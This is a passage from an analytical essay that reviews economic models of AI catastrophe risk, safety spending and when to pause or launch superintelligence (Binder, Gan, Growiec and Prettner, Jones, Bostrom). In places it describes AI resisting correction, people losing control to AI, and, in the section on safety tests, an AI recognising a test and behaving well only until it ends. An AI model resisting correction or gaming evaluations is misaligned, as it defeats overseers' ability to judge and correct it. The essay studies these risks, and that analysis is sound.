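| Acemoglu and Lensman | None from the old technology | The probability that the new technology is harmful falls from 20% to 8% |
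| Binder | About a 1% chance of extinction | The risk from AI falls from 10% to 3.7% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a halt to all technological progress, whereas Binder models a delay to the launch of one system. A pause in AI that left the rest of science alone would be closer to Binder's case, because vaccines and other protective technologies could keep improving. Even a complete halt might be worthwhile if researchers could use the time to make AI safer. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year halt would reduce total risk if it cut a separate one-off risk from AI from 10% to below 9.1%.

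Nobody knows the background risk precisely. The 0.1% in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation matches a widely cited figure from the British government's climate review. They also cite an estimate that the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, so almost all of the 0.1% must come from human activity. Someone who thinks that nuclear war and engineered pandemics would leave many survivors could reasonably use a much lower figure. With a background risk of 0.01%, Binder's formula implies launching only when the AI risk has fallen to 0.1%.

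Background risk is a reason to hurry only if AI would reduce it. Binder assumes that a successful launch eliminates it. If countries kept their nuclear weapons and remained willing to use them, launching sooner would do much less to protect people.

Some of the danger during a pause may also come from AI systems already in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the risk of operating an AI from the risk of developing a more capable one. A pause stops the development risk while it lasts, but the operating risk continues. Extending the pause by a month is worthwhile if the safety research done in that month prevents more future risk than the existing AI adds during it.

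Gan's example takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Over 18 months, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. Losing control is a broader outcome than everyone dying. At the start, a month's pause exposes people to a risk of about 0.2% from the existing AI, while ordinary safety research removes about 8% of the remaining danger. If a company pauses for a year then and moves its capability research computers to safety work, the chance of losing control falls to 15%.

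Gan chose the 8% figure so that a one-year pause with ordinary safety research would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, to match the AI Futures Project's judgment about what strict regulation could achieve. The example therefore can't show that a pause would work, but it does show how much the timing could matter. With ordinary safety research, pausing stops being worthwhile just before the end of the sixteenth month, because by then the existing AI is very dangerous and little of the development risk is left to prevent.

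A later pause can be better than an early one, because researchers may learn more from advanced systems than from early ones. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, and half of what people learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time to begin a one-year pause is after about nine months. A pause then reduces the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. If only one of these conditions holds, waiting gains almost nothing.

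## Paying to reduce the risk: Growiec and Prettner, and Jones on safety spending

Society can also pay to make AI safer, for example by hiring more safety researchers or giving them more computers, and this can change the choice between pausing and proceeding. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%. The world without AI is worth 100 to each of them, and a world where AI succeeds is worth 105 to Ana and 200 to Ben. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk to 4%. Ana had rejected AI, but proceeding is now worth 100.8 to her, so she should proceed if the programme costs her less than 0.8. Ben would have proceeded anyway, but the programme raises his expected value from 180 to 192, so he should be willing to pay up to 12 for it. The people who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to pay for safety, because they would lose the most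 if it went wrong.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

*The Economics of p(doom)*, which the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner revised in April 2026, asks how much risk a planner should accept and how much the planner should pay to remove it. The paper divides the danger into four uncertain events:

- Transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people (probability p₁).
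- It takes over the important decisions, and people can no longer intervene (p₂).
- Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃).
- Its goals are good at first, but it resists correction when they later turn out to be wrong (p₄).

The probability of doom is then

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the total is 19%. Doom here includes people permanently losing control of their future, but the calculations treat all doom as extinction.

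Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth also requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Their planner chooses between 1.75% growth with people in charge and 5% to 40% growth with AI in charge. A planner who refuses this gamble could still use AI that leaves the decisions to people, so their argument counts against handing over control as much as against building the technology.

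### How much risk the planner accepts

The planner discounts at rate ρ and values consumption C, measured as a multiple of subsistence, at (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ). Extinction has a value of zero. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept if AI would raise growth to 30% a year.

| γ | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | undefined | any | any | any |
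| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

"Any" means any risk short of certain extinction, and the undefined case occurs when both futures are infinitely valuable. Growiec and Prettner regard γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3% as realistic, which gives a limit of 0.28%. They conclude that if nobody can get the risk close to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. This conclusion fails if γ is 1 or below, because utility is then unbounded. They suggest that a low γ might still describe actual decisions if a few unusually bold executives and politicians decide for everyone.

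They also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only after some years of rapid growth. With ρ at 3%, a planner with log utility accepts this if extinction is at least 42 years away, and a planner with γ = 1.5 accepts it if extinction is at least 196 years away. The second figure restates the earlier result and adds nothing to the case for caution, because at a 3% discount rate everything after year 196 makes up only 0.28% of the value of a steady future.

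### Why the limit is so low

Jones's planner accepts a risk of 4.9% for 10% growth even with γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner's planner has a lower γ and gets much faster growth, yet accepts only 0.28%. The main reason is their assumption about subsistence. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to survive. Annual American consumption per person is roughly that many dollars, so this is like assuming a person could live on one dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, welfare today is already 99.5% of the maximum, and no amount of wealth could justify a risk above 0.5%. A year of life is worth 432 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If subsistence costs a dollar a day instead, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 5%.

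Their evidence for γ is also weak. They cite Chetty in support of 1.5, but Chetty's averages were 0.71 and 0.97. At values like those, their planner accepts enormous risks.

The welfare function also leaves out longer lives. Growiec and Prettner treat lower mortality only as a fall in the background risk of extinction. They admit that this would favour AI, but they think the background risk is tiny compared with the risk from AI. That may be true of extinction, but medicine mostly prevents individual deaths, which are far more common. In their paper on the paradox of doom, births make up for those deaths, but that won't satisfy someone who cares about the people alive now.

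The next table shows how much these two choices matter when γ is fixed at 1.5, ρ at 3% and growth with AI at 30%. It counts only living people, of whom 1% die each year without AI.

| Value of a year of life | Death rate stays at 1% | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 432 years of consumption (Growiec and Prettner) | 0.28% | 12.8% |
| 6 years of consumption (Jones) | 16.1% | 27.0% |

Either change raises the limit more than 40-fold. The 0.28% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much risk to accept from an AI that would cure diseases, and it isn't comparable with the limits in Jones's second model, which includes lower mortality.

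### What the planner would pay

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much people should pay to make AI safe if it is coming anyway. They do this only for log utility, because a planner with a higher γ would either refuse AI or give up almost all consumption. With 30% growth and ρ at 3%, a planner with log utility would pay 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

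This result is less sensitive to the assumption about subsistence. With γ = 2 and Jones's value of a year of life, the answer is still about 88%. The share is so high because the money comes from an extremely fast-growing economy. At 30% growth, people who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be back at today's level within seven years. The result doesn't imply that society should spend 87.5% of its present income on safety.

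The paper also claims that spending at least 10% of consumption would be justified even under the estimate of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of doom below 0.01%. But the calculation assumes that AI has already taken over and that the chance of extinction is then about 2%. In the paper's own breakdown of LeCun's estimate, the chance of a takeover is only 0.5%. An immediate extinction risk of 0.01% would justify spending about 0.2% of consumption.

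Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and they cite an estimate of $50 million for 2020. They may well be right, but willingness to pay is the value of removing the whole risk, and to judge the spending we also need to know how much risk each dollar removes.

### Jones's calculation from the value of a life

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed. At the usual American value of $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

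In his model, people choose how much to spend, x, before a one-off risk δ(x) arrives. They should keep spending until

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left-hand side is the welfare lost from spending one more unit. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much that unit reduces the risk, V is the value of the life people have left if they survive, and β discounts it. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

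s/(1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life / consumption),

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk and 180 for the last term, which is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying them gives 1.8%.

The full model uses γ = 2 and a ten-year period before the danger arrives. Without spending, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

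Recommended spending falls to 5.9% of GDP if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and to 7.2% if a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part. If either figure is five times lower than in the main case, the best amount is zero. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, but spending nothing was best in a third of the runs. Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school, gives the overall result as at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

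### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

These percentages are too high. Spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and, in the main case, cut each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000, yet the model recommends spending about 1.6 years' GDP. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats the ten-year spending period as a single unit of consumption, so it counts the safety bought by all ten years of spending but only a tenth of the cost.

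The next table corrects this and leaves Jones's other assumptions unchanged.

| Risk without spending | Share of GDP per year, Jones's model | Share of GDP per year, counting the full cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the full cost, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and large budgets are still justified for anyone who accepts those estimates. But they are no longer justified at a risk of 1%, and the best choice would be to spend nothing in most runs of the main simulation.

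The correction also affects whether the argument depends on counting future generations. Jones says it doesn't, and in the original model counting them only increases spending. Adding one future generation, as large as today's population and with lives worth twice as much as the years people now have left, raises spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the full cost and a 1% risk, people who care only about themselves should spend nothing, while those who also count that generation should spend about 2.7%. At a 5% risk, even people who care only about themselves should spend something.

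All of this depends on how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, their programme against global catastrophes would be about twenty times as effective per dollar as spending in Jones's main case. If they are right, self-interest justifies safety spending even when the risk is 1%.

A smaller budget doesn't need to reduce the risk as much to be worth spending. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. This is about $300 per American, so at $10 million per life it is worth spending if it cuts the risk by at least 0.003 percentage points. In Jones's main case it cuts the risk by only about 0.001 points, but mild optimism about safety research would be enough to reach 0.003.

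In Jones's model, a larger risk justifies more spending. But Growiec and Prettner argue in their paper on the paradox of doom that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, so they have less reason to invest in preventing it. Both can be right, depending on how much of the risk safety work removes. If the yearly extinction risk is 0.1%, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years, and cutting the risk by 0.05 percentage points adds 1,000 more. If the risk is 1%, the same cut adds only about five years to an expected 100. Halving the risk, however, doubles humanity's expected survival time in either case. So the paradox applies when safety work removes a fixed amount of risk, or when other dangers remain that it can't reduce, but not when it removes a fixed share of the total.

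### Does this support a pause?

A pause can also buy safety, but it delays AI's benefits. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% but wouldn't extend anyone's life, a one-year pause would reduce the welfare of someone with 40 years left who doesn't discount the future by as much as losing 3.2 years of today's consumption with log utility, or 0.8 years with γ = 2. Spending 1% of GDP on safety for ten years is equivalent to losing about 0.1 years. The pause would therefore have to reduce the risk by roughly 8 to 30 times as much to be equally good value.

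A pause could still easily be worth it. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, this one-year pause only has to cut it to below 9.1% with log utility, or below 9.7% with γ = 2. If AI would also save lives, the pause would have to cut the risk further. So high willingness to pay supports a pause, provided the time makes AI safer and nobody can buy the same safety more cheaply. Jones lists slowing down to invest in safety research as one possible strategy, but with a question mark.

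Gan compares two ways an AI company can free up computers for safety research. It can take them from its customers or from the research that makes its AI more capable, which slows development. In Gan's 18-month example, the company can cut customer services by 11.5%. Taking all the extra safety computers from customers, and using more of them early on, reduces the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%. Letting the company slow its capability research as well lowers that chance by less than one additional percentage point.

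Slowing down becomes the better option in two situations. One is when customers couldn't use the computers freed when development ends, since they then lose less from a late finish. The other is when society is willing to pay much more to reduce the risk, even if a modest budget would be better spent without slowing down. Once customers have given up about a third of their services, losing more hurts them so much that it is better to slow the research.

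Money can't replace time when safety research has to happen in sequence, or when researchers need experience with systems that don't exist yet. In an example from Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a company that moved all its computers to safety research would give that research 20 times its usual share, but its researchers would learn only 2.7 times as fast. This is because half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computers, and the other half has diminishing returns. To keep the total danger from three companies under about 5% a month, researchers would have to make the final system 57 times safer. This would take at least 17 months even if they used every computer, and none of those computers could be used to develop the AI during that time. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet that limit within 30 months, the latest date the example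 allows.

The same limit exists in Jones's main case, where half of the risk remains however much people spend. If more time would remove some of that half, a pause can be worthwhile even when more spending wouldn't help. If time wouldn't help either, people must again choose between accepting the remaining risk and never building the AI.

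## Bostrom's 2026 model: when to launch if only living people count

Safety research takes time, and people alive today have only so long to live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom returns to the person-affecting half of "Astronomical Waste" and calculates how long living people should want to wait for safer AI.

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks heart surgery is a better comparison because, unlike refusing to play roulette, refusing surgery leaves the patient in danger. A patient with advanced coronary disease might live for several more months without a bypass operation. The chance of a fatal attack on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds they will have many more years in better health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban on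 advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

The patient also has to decide when to have the operation. A more skilful surgeon may become available next year, but the patient may not live that long.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model leaves out waiting. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's mortality rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and they can expect another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a catastrophe probability of x, launching raises life expectancy when

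(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. To include quality of life, write m₀ and m₁ for the mortality rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ for how good a year of life is before and after. The break-even risk is then

1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The last column of the table shows what happens if AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself turns out to be untreatable.

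| Quality of life after launch | Break-even risk if 1,400 years remain | Break-even risk if 60 years remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing and on counting a year in the distant future as much as this one. At a discount rate of 3%, 40 years of remaining life are equivalent to 18.2 undiscounted years and 1,400 are equivalent to 32.6, so the break-even risk falls to 44%. In the comments on his LessWrong post, Bostrom calls the 1,400 years a somewhat arbitrary illustration and warns that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and it compares launching today with never launching.

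### Waiting for safer AI

In the timing model, people can launch whenever they like, and the AI gets safer while they wait. The mortality rate is 2.5% a year before the launch and about 0.07% afterwards. The catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed proportion g each year. Written as a continuous rate, this is r = −ln(1 − g), so a launch after t years has a catastrophe probability of p₀e^(−rt). A person's expected remaining life is

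E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

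If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, then r is 0.105 and the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.130/0.0243, or 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a delay of 0.7 years, or about eight months.

The delay is so short because the gains and losses from waiting are almost equal from the start. A one-year wait cuts the risk from 20% to 18%, so the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%. That is a relative gain of 2.5%, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime. In the second year the relative gain is only 2.2%, and another 2.5% of the survivors die. Binder made the same kind of comparison for humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, with a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and found that people should wait until the AI risk fell to about 1%. An individual's mortality rate in Bostrom's model is 25 times as high as that background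 risk, so people launch when the AI risk is still almost 19%.

The table gives the best delay for other initial risks and rates of progress, with no discounting and no change in quality of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
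| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If a 20% risk falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes only 0.2 percentage points while 2.5% of people die, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If it falls by 99% a year, it is down to about 0.5% within ten months, and waiting longer would reduce it only slightly. Starting from 20%, people should wait only if the risk falls by more than about 9% a year. The longest wait is 3.3 years, when the risk falls by about 24% a year.

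Bostrom released version 1.0 of the paper in February 2026. In August, the LessWrong copy was still version 1.0 and still had an error that a commenter had found in the table of delays. For an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. The LessWrong copy also differs in one place from the version 1.0 on Bostrom's website. On the website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but on LessWrong he calls it "plausible".

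Modest changes in the launch date have little effect on life expectancy. In the 20% example, life expectancy is 1,120 years with an immediate launch and 1,121 with the best delay. A five-year delay lowers it to 1,094 years, a loss of about 2%, and reduces the catastrophe probability to 12%. The commenter who found the error in Bostrom's table also calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations could wait 11 years, which would lower the risk to about 6%.

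### Why discounting changes direction

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best delay, depending on how good life is after the launch. It makes the centuries after a successful launch less valuable, which gives people less reason to risk their lives for them. In the example, a discount rate of 3% lengthens the best delay from 0.7 years to 2.6. But if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the same rate shortens the delay from about half a year to zero.

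The table shows why. It breaks down the QALYs a person gains and loses by waiting a year, using the initial rates.

| Quality after launch | ρ | Gain: a year lived before launch | Gain: lower risk | Loss: may die before launch | Loss: benefits come later | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 1 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 0 | 0.7 years |
| Same | 3% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 2.6 years |
| Twice as good | 0 | 1 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 0 | 0.5 years |
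| Twice as good | 3% | 1 | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.56 | none |

Without discounting, life after the launch is worth 1,400 QALYs, or 2,800 if it is twice as good, so one ordinary year beforehand hardly matters. At a 3% discount rate, those values fall to 33 and 65 QALYs, and the ordinary year becomes important. If quality stays the same, that year is worth more than the 0.78 QALYs lost by starting the long life later, so people should wait. If life after the launch is twice as good, starting later loses 1.56 QALYs. Each year of waiting then replaces a very good year with an ordinary one, which an impatient person minds more than a patient one does.

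In general, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = [(m₀ + ρ) − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)] / (m₀ + ρ + r).

A higher ρ raises this threshold, and so favours an earlier launch, if q₁/q₀ is greater than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r. In the example, life after the launch has to be more than 1.23 times as good as life now. This turning point doesn't depend on the initial risk or on ρ, but it does depend on how fast safety improves. It is 1.04 if the risk falls by 50% a year and 3.4 if it falls by 1% a year.

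Whether people reach the turning point may depend on how much they value extra wealth. In Jones's calibration, a year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7 if γ is 2. Even infinite wealth would then make life only 1.17 times as good, and a 3% discount rate would lengthen the best delay from 0.6 years to 1.1. With log utility, people who became ten times richer would find life 1.38 times as good, and the same discount rate would shorten the delay from 0.6 years to zero. So if AI's benefits are longer lives and more money, impatience is a reason to wait for someone with γ = 2 and a reason to hurry for someone with log utility. (Better health or happier relationships could still double the quality of life for either of them.)

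The prospect of a better life can shorten the wait only up to a point. However good life becomes, the threshold in the example cannot rise above 19% without discounting, or 34% at a 3% discount rate. Once the improvement is large enough, people care almost entirely about their chance of getting it, and a safer launch raises that chance. With an initial risk of 50%, a 3% discount rate and a life ten times as good, they should still wait about four years.

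Discounting has a much larger effect when safety progress is slow. If quality of life stays the same and a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, undiscounted life expectancy favours an immediate launch. With a 3% discount rate, the best launch date is 29 years away. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, the best date is 142 years away, beyond the lifetime of anyone alive today.

### Too many deaths in the first few years

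The model exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. A constant mortality rate of 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 more years, but it spreads deaths too evenly over time, because most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. It implies that about 200 million of the world's eight billion people will die in the next year. Bostrom puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population.

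The next table recalculates the example with a mortality rate of 0.8% during the wait and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Quality after launch | ρ | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 0.7 years | 10.8 years |
| Same | 3% | 2.6 years | 13.0 years |
| Twice as good | 0 | 0.5 years | 10.3 years |
| Twice as good | 3% | none | 2.2 years |

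The figures in the last column are a little too high, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they get older. Even so, the correction changes the answer far more than discounting does in most of these cases. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's values and his forecast of safety progress could reasonably want to wait about ten years instead of eight months. The effect of discounting still changes direction, and a 3% rate combined with a much better life still favours speed the most.

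### Risk aversion over years of life

So far, the model has treated 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40 years. To allow for people who value each additional year less, Bostrom applies the curve x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) to a person's total discounted QALYs. This total, x, includes the QALYs from today until the launch, plus those afterwards if the launch succeeds.

The health studies behind his γ of 0.26 typically find that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Since γ is 1 minus that power, Bostrom uses 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35 as low, medium and high values. Participants presumably had ordinary lifespans in mind, so the results are weak evidence about the value of years lived after age 800.

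Jones's much higher values of γ, from 1 to 3, describe how much better a given year becomes when someone has more to spend in it. Apart from any discounting, his model counts each year of life at full value, which amounts to a γ of zero over years of life. Inserting his γ of 2 into Bostrom's formula would therefore be a mistake.

People may dislike gambling with their lives more than these studies suggest, so the table shows how sensitive the result is to that dislike. It uses the example with ρ at 3% and life after the launch twice as good. Bostrom's values go up to 0.35, and the later rows apply the same formulas to higher values.

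| γ over QALYs | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20% |
| 0.15 | 2 months | 20% |
| 0.26 | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 0.35 | 1.9 years | 16% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 14% |
| 1 | 7.2 years | 9% |
| 2 | 13 years | 5% |
| 3 | 17.5 years | 3% |

Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results. That is true within his range of γ, but not for someone with a γ of 1 or more. He also tries an exponential curve, chosen to match γ = 0.26 when x is as large as the prize. With that curve, people in the example should launch at once. He prefers the power curve because it usually fits the evidence better.

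The results for γ of 1 and above are partly an artefact of counting QALYs only from today. Someone killed by an immediate launch has a total of zero, which the curve values at minus infinity. With γ = 1, even a 1% risk justifies waiting more than three months, just to keep anyone's total from being zero. A 35-year-old who also counted the years they have already lived would be less afraid of an early death, and with γ = 2 their best delay would be a little over five years instead of 13.

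Counting from today also makes people change their plans. With γ = 0.26, they decide to wait 1.1 years. If they recalculate then, the 1.1 years they have just lived no longer count, and waiting another six months seems worthwhile. With γ at 1 or above, they would decide to wait a little longer every time they recalculated, and would never launch. Without this curve, they would keep to their original plan, because the risk at which they should launch is the same whenever they calculate it.

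### Rapid progress once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists but has not been widely deployed. Researchers could then study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to run out as researchers solve the easier problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that. All the scenarios use a 3% discount rate and γ = 0.26, and assume that life is twice as good after the launch.

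If such a system were available today with a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, which would cut the risk to about 10%. Under steady progress of 10% a year, a pause of about the same length would cut it only to 18%. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, the risk will be 12% when the system arrives, and a pause of less than four months would cut it to 8%.

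The windfall also creates a reason to build the system sooner. When Bostrom lets people shorten those five years as well, their best choice is to have the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The risk at launch is 10% instead of 8%, but the launch comes four years earlier. If the system would otherwise take 20 years, they should still want it immediately. But when the initial risk is very high, such as 80%, people in the five-year case should use all five years and then pause for another three.

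Researchers will plausibly learn faster from the real system than from weaker ones, but the case for hurrying depends on the rates Bostrom assumes. He also assumes that rushing to build the system adds danger only through the loss of some years of safety research. A company that skipped security work to finish early might start its pause with a risk well above 20%.

The pause must also be safe, because in Gan's model an advanced AI can cause a disaster while its developers are still studying it. If researchers can't contain the system, they may have little time to collect the windfall.

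### Changing death rates and safety tests

Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time such systems appear, they will probably rise. AI could provoke a war between major powers or help people make biological weapons. New medicines need clinical trials and take years to reach most of the world, so they would save fewer lives at first. If the mortality rate doubled during the pause, the best pause for a system available today with a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months.

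If the death rate fell instead to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would still be 1.3 years at a discount rate of 3%, but 5.1 years at 1.5%. With few people dying, the main drawback of waiting is that a better life comes later, and a patient person minds this less. Again, a higher discount rate favours speed when AI makes life much better.

People could change their plans as soon as they expect mortality to fall. Bostrom imagines them becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years before launching and face about the same risk of dying first as they would over ten years at today's rates. A modest breakthrough against ageing could therefore do more to justify a long pause than any plausible change in γ or ρ.

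People might also learn during the pause how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's model of safety tests, they start by treating risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, while one with an 80% risk passes one time out of five. A single pass is therefore good evidence against an 80% risk but does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

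The best policy is then to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. If a system is available today and progress slows to 5% a year, the average wait is 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1%, 2.7 years if it was 20% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Without tests, people would have to choose the same wait for every case, and the best wait is 3.9 years. Testing lengthens the average wait to about five years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress slows only to 10% a year, testing instead shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk, because people can launch the safer systems earlier.

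Across all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, tests raise expected utility by less than 4%. Better tests would raise it more, but real tests could be worse than the modelled ones. For example, an AI that recognised a test and behaved well until it was over would pass more often than it should. And as Bostrom points out, tests are useless if companies launch regardless of the results.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

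Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then be ready to slow down before they scale it up and deploy it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but a reader who accepts his main assumptions and puts the initial risk at 20% will usually conclude that development should go faster than it otherwise would.

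The advice also requires that somebody can stop at the right moment. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to give up some of its lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 he thought any lead was only a few months, barely enough for the first part of the windfall. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the armed forces. A worldwide ban would cover them too, but it would need strict enforcement and be more likely never to be lifted. He also suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

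Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

- **Bad timing.** People may pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help. If nobody heeds the warnings and no disaster follows, the public may stop listening to the people who gave them.
- **Development elsewhere.** Research could move to secret projects, less careful countries or the military. Countries might cheat on an agreement or accuse one another of cheating, and talk of a pause could itself convince governments that AI is worth racing for.
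- **Bad rules and politics.** Regulation might add paperwork without reducing the danger. Campaigners could become violent, and AI companies could unite against safety researchers. A government powerful enough to enforce a pause might become totalitarian.
- **Danger during and after the pause.** People would remain exposed to existing AI and to other threats that better AI could reduce. A recession could make conflict more likely. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI could advance in a sudden leap when the pause ended.
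- **No end.** A short pause could turn into a permanent ban.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these, and many are arguments for designing a pause well. Some also apply to going faster, since a race can push AI into the military. Calls for a pause might do some good even if they fail, for instance by increasing funding for safety research.

The simpler timing models don't account for a sudden leap after a pause. Gan begins with a benchmark in which a company resumes exactly the path it was on before the pause. This no longer holds if computing power keeps growing during the pause, because the company restarts with more of it. A pause that also limited the growth of computing power would reduce this problem.

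A pause might become permanent even if nobody intends it to. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. An ordinary discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain the swimmer's reluctance. People who feel the same way about launching superintelligence could postpone it each time the date arrived. Competition between companies would probably prevent this, but a single company or international body in control of the launch might delay indefinitely.

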